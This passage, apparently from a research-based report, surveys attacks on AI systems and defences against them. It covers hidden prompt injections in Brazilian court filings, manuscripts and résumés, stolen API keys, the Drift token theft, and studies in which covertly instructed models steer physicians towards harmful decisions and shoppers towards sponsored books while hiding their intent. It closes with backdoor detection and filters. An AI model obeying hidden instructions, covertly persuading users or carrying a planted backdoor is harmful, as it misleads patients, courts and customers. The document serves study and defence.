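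The hidden text did not affect any ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. For 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reporters tested whether the text could have influenced an AI by giving the motion to ChatGPT and asking for a decision. ChatGPT rejected the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. One trial with one model is weak evidence, but it fits the low success rate of crude commands on the live web.

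The man told 404 Media that his text could have done no harm. He said that if the court had no AI system, nothing would happen, and if it had one, his audit would reveal it. He did not mention the only outcome that would have helped him win, in which an AI tool obeyed the text and nobody noticed.

He also objected that a clerk might scan his paper filings, so faint grey text could still reach a machine. He has a point, since Clusmann and colleagues found that some models follow barely visible lettering in images. Alston & Bird, a law firm, still considers paper an effective remedy because prompt injection is a digital technique. Any text he hid on paper would also have to be in ink that a person could find.

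Three months earlier, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, had dealt with a more calculated attempt. The claimant's side had hidden white text in the document that opened the lawsuit, instructing AI systems to contest the claim only superficially and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. The likely target was the opposing lawyers, who might have used AI to draft their defence. According to a court statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), Galileu, an AI tool for Brazil's labour courts, detected the text, kept it out of its own processing and alerted the user. The judge examined the passage himself before acting. The statement comes from the court that developed Galileu and gives no figures for how often the tool misses hidden text.

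The judge imposed a joint penalty of 10 per cent of the claim's value, as Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) reports. The claim was for R$842,500.87, according to Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, so the penalty was about R$84,250. Suppose the hidden text, if nobody noticed it, would have raised the chance of winning the full sum by 20 percentage points. With q as the chance of discovery, the attempt would pay whenever

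(1 − q) × 0.20 × R$842,500 > q × R$84,250

which is true for any q below two-thirds. The 20 points are invented, and the formula leaves out the damage to a lawyer's career, which could easily matter more than the fine.

OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes another case, in which a labour court in the state of Bahia fined a lawyer in July after Galileu detected a hidden prompt meant to influence the tool itself. That month, a technical note from the CNJ (2026), the council that oversees Brazil's courts, supported a security programme for judicial AI. The note treats prompt injection as a real risk and lists attachments, comments and file metadata among the places where a party could hide it.

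### Manuscripts and job applications

Some scientists have hidden instructions for AI systems in their manuscripts to get better reviews. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a manuscript before accepting it, and some of these reviewers hand the job to a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 manuscripts, most of them in computer science. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions told the AI to give a positive review or not to mention weaknesses.

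One co-author, at the South Korean university KAIST, called the practice inappropriate and said he would withdraw his paper. A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended it as a check on lazy reviewers who use AI. That defence is unconvincing because an instruction meant to catch those reviewers doesn't need to ask for praise, which benefits the paper's author.

The publisher Elsevier banned reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature allowed it for parts of the work. The International Conference on Machine Learning condemned hidden requests for praise as misconduct, but in 2026 it used hidden text itself to detect reviewers' use of AI. It put instructions in manuscripts that made a chatbot include certain phrases in its review. In March it rejected 497 papers connected with reviewers who had agreed not to use AI and had used it anyway. The episode confirms that some reviewers pass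 manuscripts to chatbots, so the hidden text in Nikkei's report could have reached a chatbot, but nobody has shown that it got a paper accepted.

Job applicants have a similar motive, because many employers use software to sort applications. Alston & Bird describe hidden commands in résumés as routine but give no count. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, was finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. The newspaper also reported that Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, estimated that 1 per cent of the résumés it handled in the first half of 2025 contained such a trick.

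The two companies probably counted different things. Some applicants hide keywords copied from the job advertisement, an old technique that doesn't involve giving commands. Even the lower figure is far above the rate of one web host in 87,000 that Khodayari and colleagues found. Applicants know that software may well read their documents and that a better score could lead to an interview, whereas most website owners can't expect a similar benefit.

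Some recruiters reject an applicant when they find hidden text. The companies' figures count attempts, and successful applicants usually cannot tell whether they succeeded because of the hidden text or their work experience. To measure the benefit, an employer would have to score the same résumés with and without the hidden text.

### Spoofing in financial markets

In an older parallel from financial trading, investigators could measure the profit. Trading programs watch the order book, a list of current offers to buy and sell, and many raise their prices when buy orders build up. Spoofers mislead other traders about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. The US Congress outlawed spoofing in 2010.

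In November 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under that law. The appeals court's 2017 opinion in *United States v. Coscia* explains how his software worked:

1. It placed a small order to sell contracts slightly above the current price.
2. It placed large buy orders, which made demand look strong.
3. Other traders, many of them using programs, raised their bids and bought his contracts at the higher price.
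4. It cancelled the large orders, then repeated the process in reverse to buy contracts back cheaply.

A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. This contrast was strong evidence that he never wanted the large orders filled.

Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks in 2011. In 2013 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission made him give up this profit and pay the same amount again as a penalty. Under the simple profit formula, having to pay $2.8 million would deter only a trader who thought the chance of getting caught was above 50 per cent. The three-year prison sentence after his criminal trial was probably a better deterrent.

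The gain is confirmed, but the victims' programs may not have used AI. They reacted to orders that really were in the market for a moment, and a human trader could have made the same mistake. The case is most like the example of the school that counts books in pupils' homes. A large order that its owner can cancel within a second costs almost nothing to place, so it is weak evidence of what he wants to buy.

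The evidence on newer trading systems comes from simulations. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a trading program that combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of news headlines. The attacker could alter headlines on a single day, either by replacing letters in a company's name with lookalikes, so that the model failed to recognise the company, or by adding hidden text that changed the apparent tone of the news. In a simulation covering 14 months, a one-day attack reduced the program's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

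This shows that the program's owner could lose money, but not that the attacker would profit. To profit, the attacker would also have to predict the program's trades and bet on them, and the program would have to trade enough to move the price. Coscia didn't need to predict other traders' reactions because he could see them immediately.

### Who pays for stolen AI access

AI companies usually identify a customer's software by an API key, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. Anyone with the key can run the models, and the customer is billed.

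In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, accusing them of using stolen keys. Two months later it named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the network divided the work. Members collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources. Creators wrote tools for misusing the AI services, and providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels.

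Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) adds that the network used reverse proxies, which are servers that sit between the user and the AI service. A reverse proxy can attach a stolen key to each request it passes on, so the buyer never needs to see the key and the service registers the request as the victim's. According to the complaint, the defendants also bypassed Microsoft's safety measures and made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. Three of the users apparently broke no content rules and may just have wanted access to the models without paying full price.

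A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network relied on. Members then began to blame one another. Microsoft's lawyers also received an email about a proxy that supposedly had more than 3,500 users. The sender suggested that the thefts might total millions of dollars, but could have been trying to get a rival into trouble. The complaint contains allegations, not court findings, so it is good evidence of how the trade works but weaker evidence of its size.

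The bill goes first to the customer whose key was stolen. Microsoft's customer agreement, as quoted in the complaint, makes customers responsible for controlling their users' access and for any use that breaks the agreement. A thief is not clearly one of the customer's users, so this clause alone does not settle who must ultimately pay.

A three-person software company in Mexico normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. In February 2026 somebody used its stolen API key to run up $82,314.44 in charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Google pointed to shared responsibility, under which the provider secures its platform and customers secure their keys. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that the company asked for relief and that Google had not offered to adjust the bill.

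Budgets did not always prevent large bills. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes a customer whose forgotten public key let an attacker send 60,000 requests and exceed a $1,400 spending cap. A user in Japan reported that their bill grew from $44,000 to $128,000 even after they had paused the service. These accounts come largely from the victims' own posts, and they don't show who took the keys or whether anyone resold the access.

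The design of the keys was part of the problem. Google had long used the same kind of key to identify projects, and developers often put these keys in public web pages. The security company Truffle Security warned that the keys could also give access to Gemini once a developer had switched it on. Since 19 June 2026, the Gemini service has rejected unrestricted keys.

Stolen access can be profitable even at a very low price, because the thief does not pay for the computing. If a reseller had charged a tenth of the normal price for everything the Mexican company's key was used for, he would have earned about $8,200 and left the company with a bill of about $82,000. He would also have had a strong incentive to use the key quickly, before the company cancelled it.

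Some buyers of underground AI services may not know what they are paying for. Google found that one such service, Xanthorox, claimed to be an independent model but relied partly on commercial AI services whose restrictions its operators had bypassed. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell custom models and AI-powered hacking services.

By autumn 2026, national security agencies were concerned about resold access. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, three officials at the UK's NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes them as explaining that attackers combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attacks are confirmed, and their effects ranged from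 outages to compromised systems, but the press reports give no figure for how many involved resold access.

Free models with downloadable parameters may reduce the demand for stolen keys. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that older open models such as DeepSeek worked well enough for many criminal groups. He also described an attack on a health care organisation in Argentina, in which an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a SQL injection flaw in 90 minutes. A stolen account still gives criminals access to stronger models and makes their requests look like a paying customer's.

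The same hacking software can help thieves find more keys. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's warning that in minutes AI can find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Officials added that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

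### The Drift compromise

A company can lose data through an AI product even if it protects its own keys. Businesses use Drift, an AI chat assistant from the American company Salesloft, to talk to potential customers on their websites. Many of these businesses connected Drift to Salesforce, which stores customer records. For each connection, Drift held an access token that let it read and write records without a password.

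Salesloft reported that intruders had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. Google's security researchers found that the intruders used these tokens from 8 to 18 August to export data from Salesforce. The intrusion may have affected more than 700 organisations. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens, which ended this access.

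The stolen material included business contacts and the text of customer support requests. The intruders searched it for passwords and cloud access keys that could give access to other systems. Cloudflare, an internet services company, found 104 of its tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler also lost data.

The theft of data is therefore confirmed, but the victims' financial losses are not. The thieves did not need to mislead Drift's language model, so even complete resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the theft. A hospital would face the same risk if it gave an outside company's assistant a token for its patient records.

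In July 2025, an intruder altered Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, by adding an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version to customers before discovering the change. Amazon said a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running and that no customer resources were affected.

### Why reported cases are a biased sample

How cases are discovered affects which kinds of attack appear in the record. Judge Spader noticed white space, and Galileu found text that a person could not see. A filing that misled an AI system with ordinary visible prose would have contained neither clue. Suppose people make 100 crude attempts and 100 subtle ones, and investigators discover 50 of the crude attempts but only two of the subtle ones. Crude attempts would then make up 96 per cent of known cases but only half of all attempts.

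Victims and investigators also differ in how much they reveal. Courts publish their decisions, while an employer can reject a dishonest applicant without telling anyone. A customer who gets a quick refund for stolen AI access has little reason to post about it, so public complaints probably overrepresent large bills and refused refunds. Companies that disclose attacks on their own products may choose the ones they stopped.

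AI providers also have a limited view of misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models. The most capable attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so its reports probably understate what these attackers do.

Financial regulators in the Coscia case could infer what he intended by comparing thousands of his orders, because exchanges record each order and its cancellation to a fraction of a second. Investigators who suspect that somebody has misled a hiring tool or a lawyer's AI assistant have no such central record.

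## Trials with people: whether doctors and shoppers notice a steered system

Without such a record, the main protection is usually the person who reads the AI system's answer. Utah's pilots depend on doctors who review prescriptions, and a shopper who asks an assistant for advice usually makes the final choice. Several research teams have tested this protection by giving people bad advice on purpose.

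### A model told to mislead doctors

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of severe brain injuries, strokes and similar conditions. The physicians made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with the help of a conversational AI model.

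Each physician used the same model under two conditions, with hidden instructions to steer them towards correct options in one and harmful options in the other. Experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful, so the researchers could measure the steering by counting how often physicians chose each kind. Because every physician worked under both conditions, a difference in skill between two groups can't explain the result.

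| | Model told to help | Model told to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The figures cover 2,485 decisions, about 11 per physician. If half of these fell under each condition, and every physician had the same 49 per cent chance of going wrong each time, the share making at least one harmful decision would be

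1 − 0.51^5.5 ≈ 98 per cent

The actual share was 84 per cent, so some physicians, or some cases, were probably harder to steer than others. Barrit and colleagues found that clinical experience gave no clear protection, so it doesn't seem to explain the difference.

Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it and 49 reported something odd. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering. A doctor who thinks an assistant has made an ordinary mistake may correct that mistake and go on trusting the rest of its advice.

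This was a severe test because the model had been instructed to mislead the physicians and had a whole conversation in which to do it. A vendor could arrange that, as could an intruder who rewrote the system prompt. One line hidden in a referral letter would usually have less influence, so the 49 per cent figure is a poor estimate of what such an injection would achieve. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, adds that the cases were simulated and that the experiment does not show that everyday tools behave this way. The experiment also compared a harmful assistant with a good one, so it does not establish how well the physicians would have done alone.

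The test may have been too easy in one respect, because experts considered the target options harmful, which should have given the physicians a reason to object. A drug company that paid for steering would prefer a choice that a doctor could defend, such as its own brand of a suitable drug.

On a real ward, a colleague might object to a doctor's bad decision, but colleagues can also encourage one. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes a simulation in which 38 intensive care doctors received safe and unsafe AI advice at a mock bedside. An experimenter playing the nurse influenced a few of the doctors to accept unsafe advice.

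Doctors might also notice a steered system from their patients' progress. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested something close to this in two online experiments with 223 doctors, which Khusainov (2026) describes in the Russian publication Medical Insider. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system classified each fictional patient as supposedly more or less responsive to the drug, and the doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the wrong classification although the recoveries contradicted it. In one experiment, the doctors also failed to recognise that the drug had no effect.

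### Over-reliance without any steering

Doctors also follow wrong advice from systems that don't try to persuade them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore evidence against it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

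| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

These falls are about as large as the one in the neurocritical care experiment, although the "AI" here supplied only a rating, with no argument for it. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a good part of the fall that Barrit and colleagues measured may come from ordinary over-reliance rather than skilled persuasion. To separate the two, researchers would need a third condition in which the model named the harmful option without any explanation.

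Experience helped against the bare suggestions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people in which experienced primary care physicians also coped much better with the AI's mistakes. Xu, one of the researchers, explained that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat it as part of the evidence. A model that can answer an expert's doubts in conversation may remove this advantage, an untested explanation that would fit the steering experiment, where experience gave no clear protection.

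Two studies suggest that telling doctors that advice comes from an AI is unlikely to make them much more careful. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as AI output. Inaccurate advice lowered the physicians' accuracy under either label, as *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* notes. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) similarly reports that internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed a specialist or an AI had made them.

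Displaying the AI's uncertainty looks more promising. In a trial reported in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, 30 pharmacists checked filled prescriptions with AI help. Bad advice lowered their accuracy when the AI gave only its verdict, but displaying its uncertainty protected them against advice to approve the wrong medication. This may work only for accidental errors, because an altered image can make a classifier confidently wrong, and a dishonest vendor could display any figure. Written explanations are less reliable even without an attacker. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

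One trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's assessment. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot. But nobody had rigged this chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have rejected harmful advice.

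### Shoppers and sponsored books

Shoppers usually know less about a product than a radiologist knows about mammograms. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reported that a chatbot could shift shoppers' preferences without their noticing. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran a much larger test in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

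One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The other four groups used a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each shopper's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and the table gives the average for each group. Shoppers who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
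|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did, and the effect was about the same with all five models. Hiding the intent to persuade reduced choices of the sponsor's products by about 20 percentage points and roughly halved the detection score. A company that feared exposure more than lost sales might accept that trade-off.

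The models rarely made false claims, but they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals and attached more caveats to the rivals. Playing down the rivals in these ways predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. Because the models selected their own tactics, the analysis can't prove which tactic caused the choice. A shopper would have to read up on the rival books to notice the slant, and the missing drawbacks on product pages pose the same difficulty.

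The shoppers probably lost little. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, and the sponsored books were no worse than the rest on average. When offered a $1 bonus instead of their book, 30 to 39 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, that share fell by about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Someone buying a medicine or a pension would have more to lose, but might also check more carefully.

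*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that did test worse products. The 233 participants faced financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a weight-loss medication or dealing with criticism at work, each with one best option and three inferior ones. AI advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. A person with a 10 per cent chance of preferring it beforehand would then have a chance of about 36 to 47 per cent.

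In the financial scenarios, 79 to 87 per cent of participants called the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. A company relying on customer ratings to detect a hijacked adviser would see only a modest drop in those ratings.

### Whether labels help

In the book experiment, labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. The labels may have helped somewhat, but even a 12-point reduction would leave about half the shoppers choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled condition a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison less reliable.

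*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) studied 179 people using a chatbot that sometimes worked personalised advertisements into its answers. Even with a disclosure, 49 per cent noticed no advertisement. Disclosure also made people rate the chatbot as less trustworthy and more intrusive, which gives even an honest company a reason to keep its labels discreet.

The wording of a disclosure may matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence on their views about public policy. About 79 per cent of those who saw this disclosure remembered it. A label that only said "AI" could add little, because 98 per cent of the people without one already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The study measured opinions about policy rather than purchases, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) notes that there has been little systematic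 research on disclosure in chatbot advertising.

Even a perfect label would protect people only from sponsors who disclose their role. A thief who has hijacked an assistant won't add a label, and Practice Fusion did not tell doctors that a drug maker had paid for its pain alerts.

### What a reviewer can catch

Human review is most useful when the reviewer has evidence that the system did not supply or select. For example, a doctor who reads a note with triple the usual dose of OxyContin can compare it with the standard dose. Review is much weaker when the system has also shaped the evidence, as with the radiologists who diagnosed tumours that software had added to CT scans. It is also weak after a long conversation in which the model has emphasised some points over others.

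In the study that Columbia DBMI describes, clinicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Hospitals could ask doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* lists this among several safeguards, which it presents as untested. It would also take time, and AI assistants appeal partly because they save time.

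Doctors may also have a legal reason to defer to an AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, a hospital that relies on its doctors to reject bad advice is asking them to take a personal risk each time they do.

Comparing many cases can reveal a bias that no single case would. A rise in harmful decisions from 2 to 49 per cent would be obvious in a few dozen records, although almost none of the physicians suspected it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a statistically significant rise from 2 to 4 per cent, an investigator would need about 1,100 decisions made with the suspect system and 1,100 made without it.

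## Tests of filters, robust training and warnings

Doctors and shoppers rarely notice when an AI system has been manipulated, so engineers also try to make these systems harder to manipulate. They can train a model on examples of attacks, filter its inputs, teach it whose instructions to follow, or warn it about manipulation.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, engineers show a classifier altered images while it is still learning, each with its correct label. Madry and colleagues, who developed projected gradient descent, wrote the aim as one calculation inside another:

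min over θ of the average of [ max over d of J(θ, x + d, y) ], with every pixel of d between −e and e

As before, J is the error, θ the parameters, x the image and y its correct label, while d is the attacker's change. The inner part finds the change that most increases the current classifier's error, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to make that maximum error as small as possible. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so engineers run a few steps of projected gradient descent on each batch of images and then train on the altered images. Seven attack steps need seven gradient computations, plus one for the parameters, so training takes about eight times as much computing as usual.

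For the weighted-sum classifier described earlier, the inner part does have an exact answer. The worst change lowers a diseased scan's score by 0.39 in the example, so the scan is safe only if it scores above 0.39 instead of above zero. Training can reduce this drop by shrinking the thousands of small weights and relying on a few strong features. But the classifier then loses the help of faint signs spread over many pixels, which are also useful for ordinary scans.

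Madry and colleagues measured the trade-off on small everyday photographs, with changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each network labelled correctly.

| Training | Unaltered photographs | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |

Gerhart and Iyangar found a similar trade-off in images of skin disease. Losing 7.9 percentage points of accuracy would be serious in a clinic. The chest classifier built by Finlayson's team misread 51 of every 1,000 ordinary X-rays, and the same loss would raise that to 130. Medical classifiers may lose more or less accuracy, depending on how much they rely on faint patterns.

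Even partial protection could ruin a fraud. In the mole example, an altered photograph earned the clinic $150 a claim when it worked 70 per cent of the time. If adversarial training halved that rate, the clinic would expect

0.35 × $500 − $100 − 0.005 × $20,000 = −$25

In exchange, the insurer would make more mistakes on honest claims. If it received 100,000 honest photographs a year, a loss of 7.9 percentage points in accuracy would mean 7,900 more wrong decisions. This trade-off makes sense only if altered photographs are common or cost the insurer a lot of money.

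Adversarial training also protects only against the kind and size of change used in training. A classifier trained on faint changes may still fail when somebody adds a conspicuous patch. Even for faint changes, the method gives no guarantee, unlike certified robustness, which proves that no change up to a set size can alter an answer.

### Why most alarms can be false

A filter examines an input before the model uses it and flags anything suspicious. Its detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest inputs it flags by mistake. Neither rate tells a hospital how many of its alarms will be real, because that also depends on how common attacks are:

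share of alarms that are real = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Suppose a hospital receives 100,000 documents and its filter has d = 93 per cent and f = 1.2 per cent. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured roughly these rates in *SCI-Defense* for a filter that screens product listings and web pages.

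| Share of documents that are attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,300 | 1,080 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 1,199 | 7% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1 | 1,200 | 0.09% |

The first row resembles ManpowerGroup's experience with résumés, and the last uses the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found for web hosts. If a clerk needs five minutes to check an alarm, the hospital in the last row would spend 100 hours checking alarms for each attack it finds. Staff would probably stop reading the alarms long before then. In the middle row, half the alarms would be real only if the false positive rate were about 0.09 per cent, 13 times lower than the rate in that row.

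When attacks are rare, filters are therefore better suited to settings where their mistakes do little harm. A shopping platform can move a suspicious listing down the page and let the seller appeal, but a hospital that automatically rejects a suspicious referral letter may delay a patient's treatment.

### Filters for promotional text

Most older filters look for garbled text, commands or harmful content, and a well-written sales pitch has none of these. SCI-Defense looks for persuasion instead. A language model reads each listing and scores it from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on rival products, and a story that leads to a verdict. The strongest device usually decides the result. If its score m is at least 0.65, the listing receives an overall score of at least

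0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

and the system flags anything at 0.55 or above. The model scores in steps of 0.1, so a listing with 0.7 on its strongest device gets 0.53 and normally passes, while one with 0.8 gets 0.59 and goes to the bottom of the ranking. The platform can tell the seller which device caused the problem. Two simpler checks look for unnatural text and inflated relevance.

Yu and colleagues tested the filter on 1,152 attacks made with the ranking program of Jin and colleagues, which three of the four researchers on Yu's team had helped to develop. The attacked items reached the top three in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent without an attack and 6.7 per cent with the filter. The rate with the filter is below 17 per cent because flagged items go to the bottom, even if they would have ranked high without the attack.

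The filter caught 98 to 100 per cent of the attacks on Amazon products but only 50 to 77 per cent of those on informational web pages, where the persuasion was less obvious. It wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of honest texts, whereas each filter in GEO-Bench flagged about 6 per cent of honest descriptions. A filter for unnatural language caught at most about 5 per cent of the same attacks.

A platform could also cut every description to 500 characters. On a smaller set of queries, this blocked 104 of 105 successful attacks, the same number as SCI-Defense. But it pushed 48 of 1,078 legitimate products out of the top three, compared with 6 for SCI-Defense, and it could not identify who was cheating.

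SCI-Defense often fails when a seller manipulates the ranking without making a persuasive argument. It caught only 2.7 per cent of rewrites that added statistics and 0.8 per cent of texts that claimed a product suited every imaginable user. These methods changed products' rankings much less than the optimised sales pitches did. To catch them, a platform would have to check the claims against other information about the product.

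GEO Defender, from September 2026, protects AI search at two points. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, first changed the program that chooses which five of ten pages the language model will read. Using pairs of pages, an original and a version rewritten for AI search, they trained the program to prefer the original. A second training objective kept it from disrupting the order of the honest pages. They then had a language model compare successful and failed defences and write advice about using sources. The search engine adds this advice to the prompt, so the method also works with commercial models whose parameters outsiders cannot change.

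The test covered 616 cases, seven existing rewriting methods and five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. An attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a source. The last column shows the use of honest pages relative to that in an unattacked system, which is set at 100.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 87.8 |
| Filter for unusual text | 50.0 | 87.7 |
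| Fixed safety instruction | 47.0 | 83.3 |
| GEO Defender | 6.2 | 94.1 |

With GPT-5.5, the fixed instruction reduced attack success from 45.5 to 36.4 per cent, but use of honest pages also fell, from 89.7 to 71.7 per cent. The model became more reluctant to use sources in general. The retrained ranking program, used alone, cut attack success to 10.1 per cent, with use of honest pages at 98.8 per cent.

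These figures show that GEO Defender suppresses rewritten pages, but not necessarily that it protects users. The rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals, and a model would have cited some of them even without the rewriting. The ranking program also learns to prefer the older version whatever the owner's motive for changing it, so a small firm that adds accurate statistics to a vague page could lose visibility as much as a firm trying to manipulate the model.

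### Looking for backdoors in training images

A filter on the images a hospital receives can't remove a backdoor that somebody planted during training. Engineers can search for one by comparing how a trained network represents the images in each category. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested a free tool that combines two such methods. One finds the direction in which the network's internal numbers for a category vary most and ranks images by how far they lie along it. The other splits the category into two groups and flags the smaller one if it contains at most 35 per cent of the images.

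Tamang planted the white-square backdoor from the hospital example in 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the training images and repeated each test five times. With chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, the grouping method found at least 99.5 per cent of the poisoned images on average. A randomly chosen poisoned image had a higher combined score than a randomly chosen clean one at least 99.6 per cent of the time.

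The tool failed on everyday photographs when 10 per cent were poisoned. The grouping method flagged nothing, and the combined score did little better than guessing, at 54.5 per cent. Meanwhile the backdoor worked on 97.2 per cent of triggered images. The 35 per cent limit offers a likely explanation for the grouping method's failure. Each of the ten categories originally held a tenth of the photographs, so after the poisoning the target category contained

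0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 50 per cent

false members, too many for the tool to treat as a suspicious minority. In the X-ray test the share was only 28 per cent. Tamang has no explanation for why the other method failed as well.

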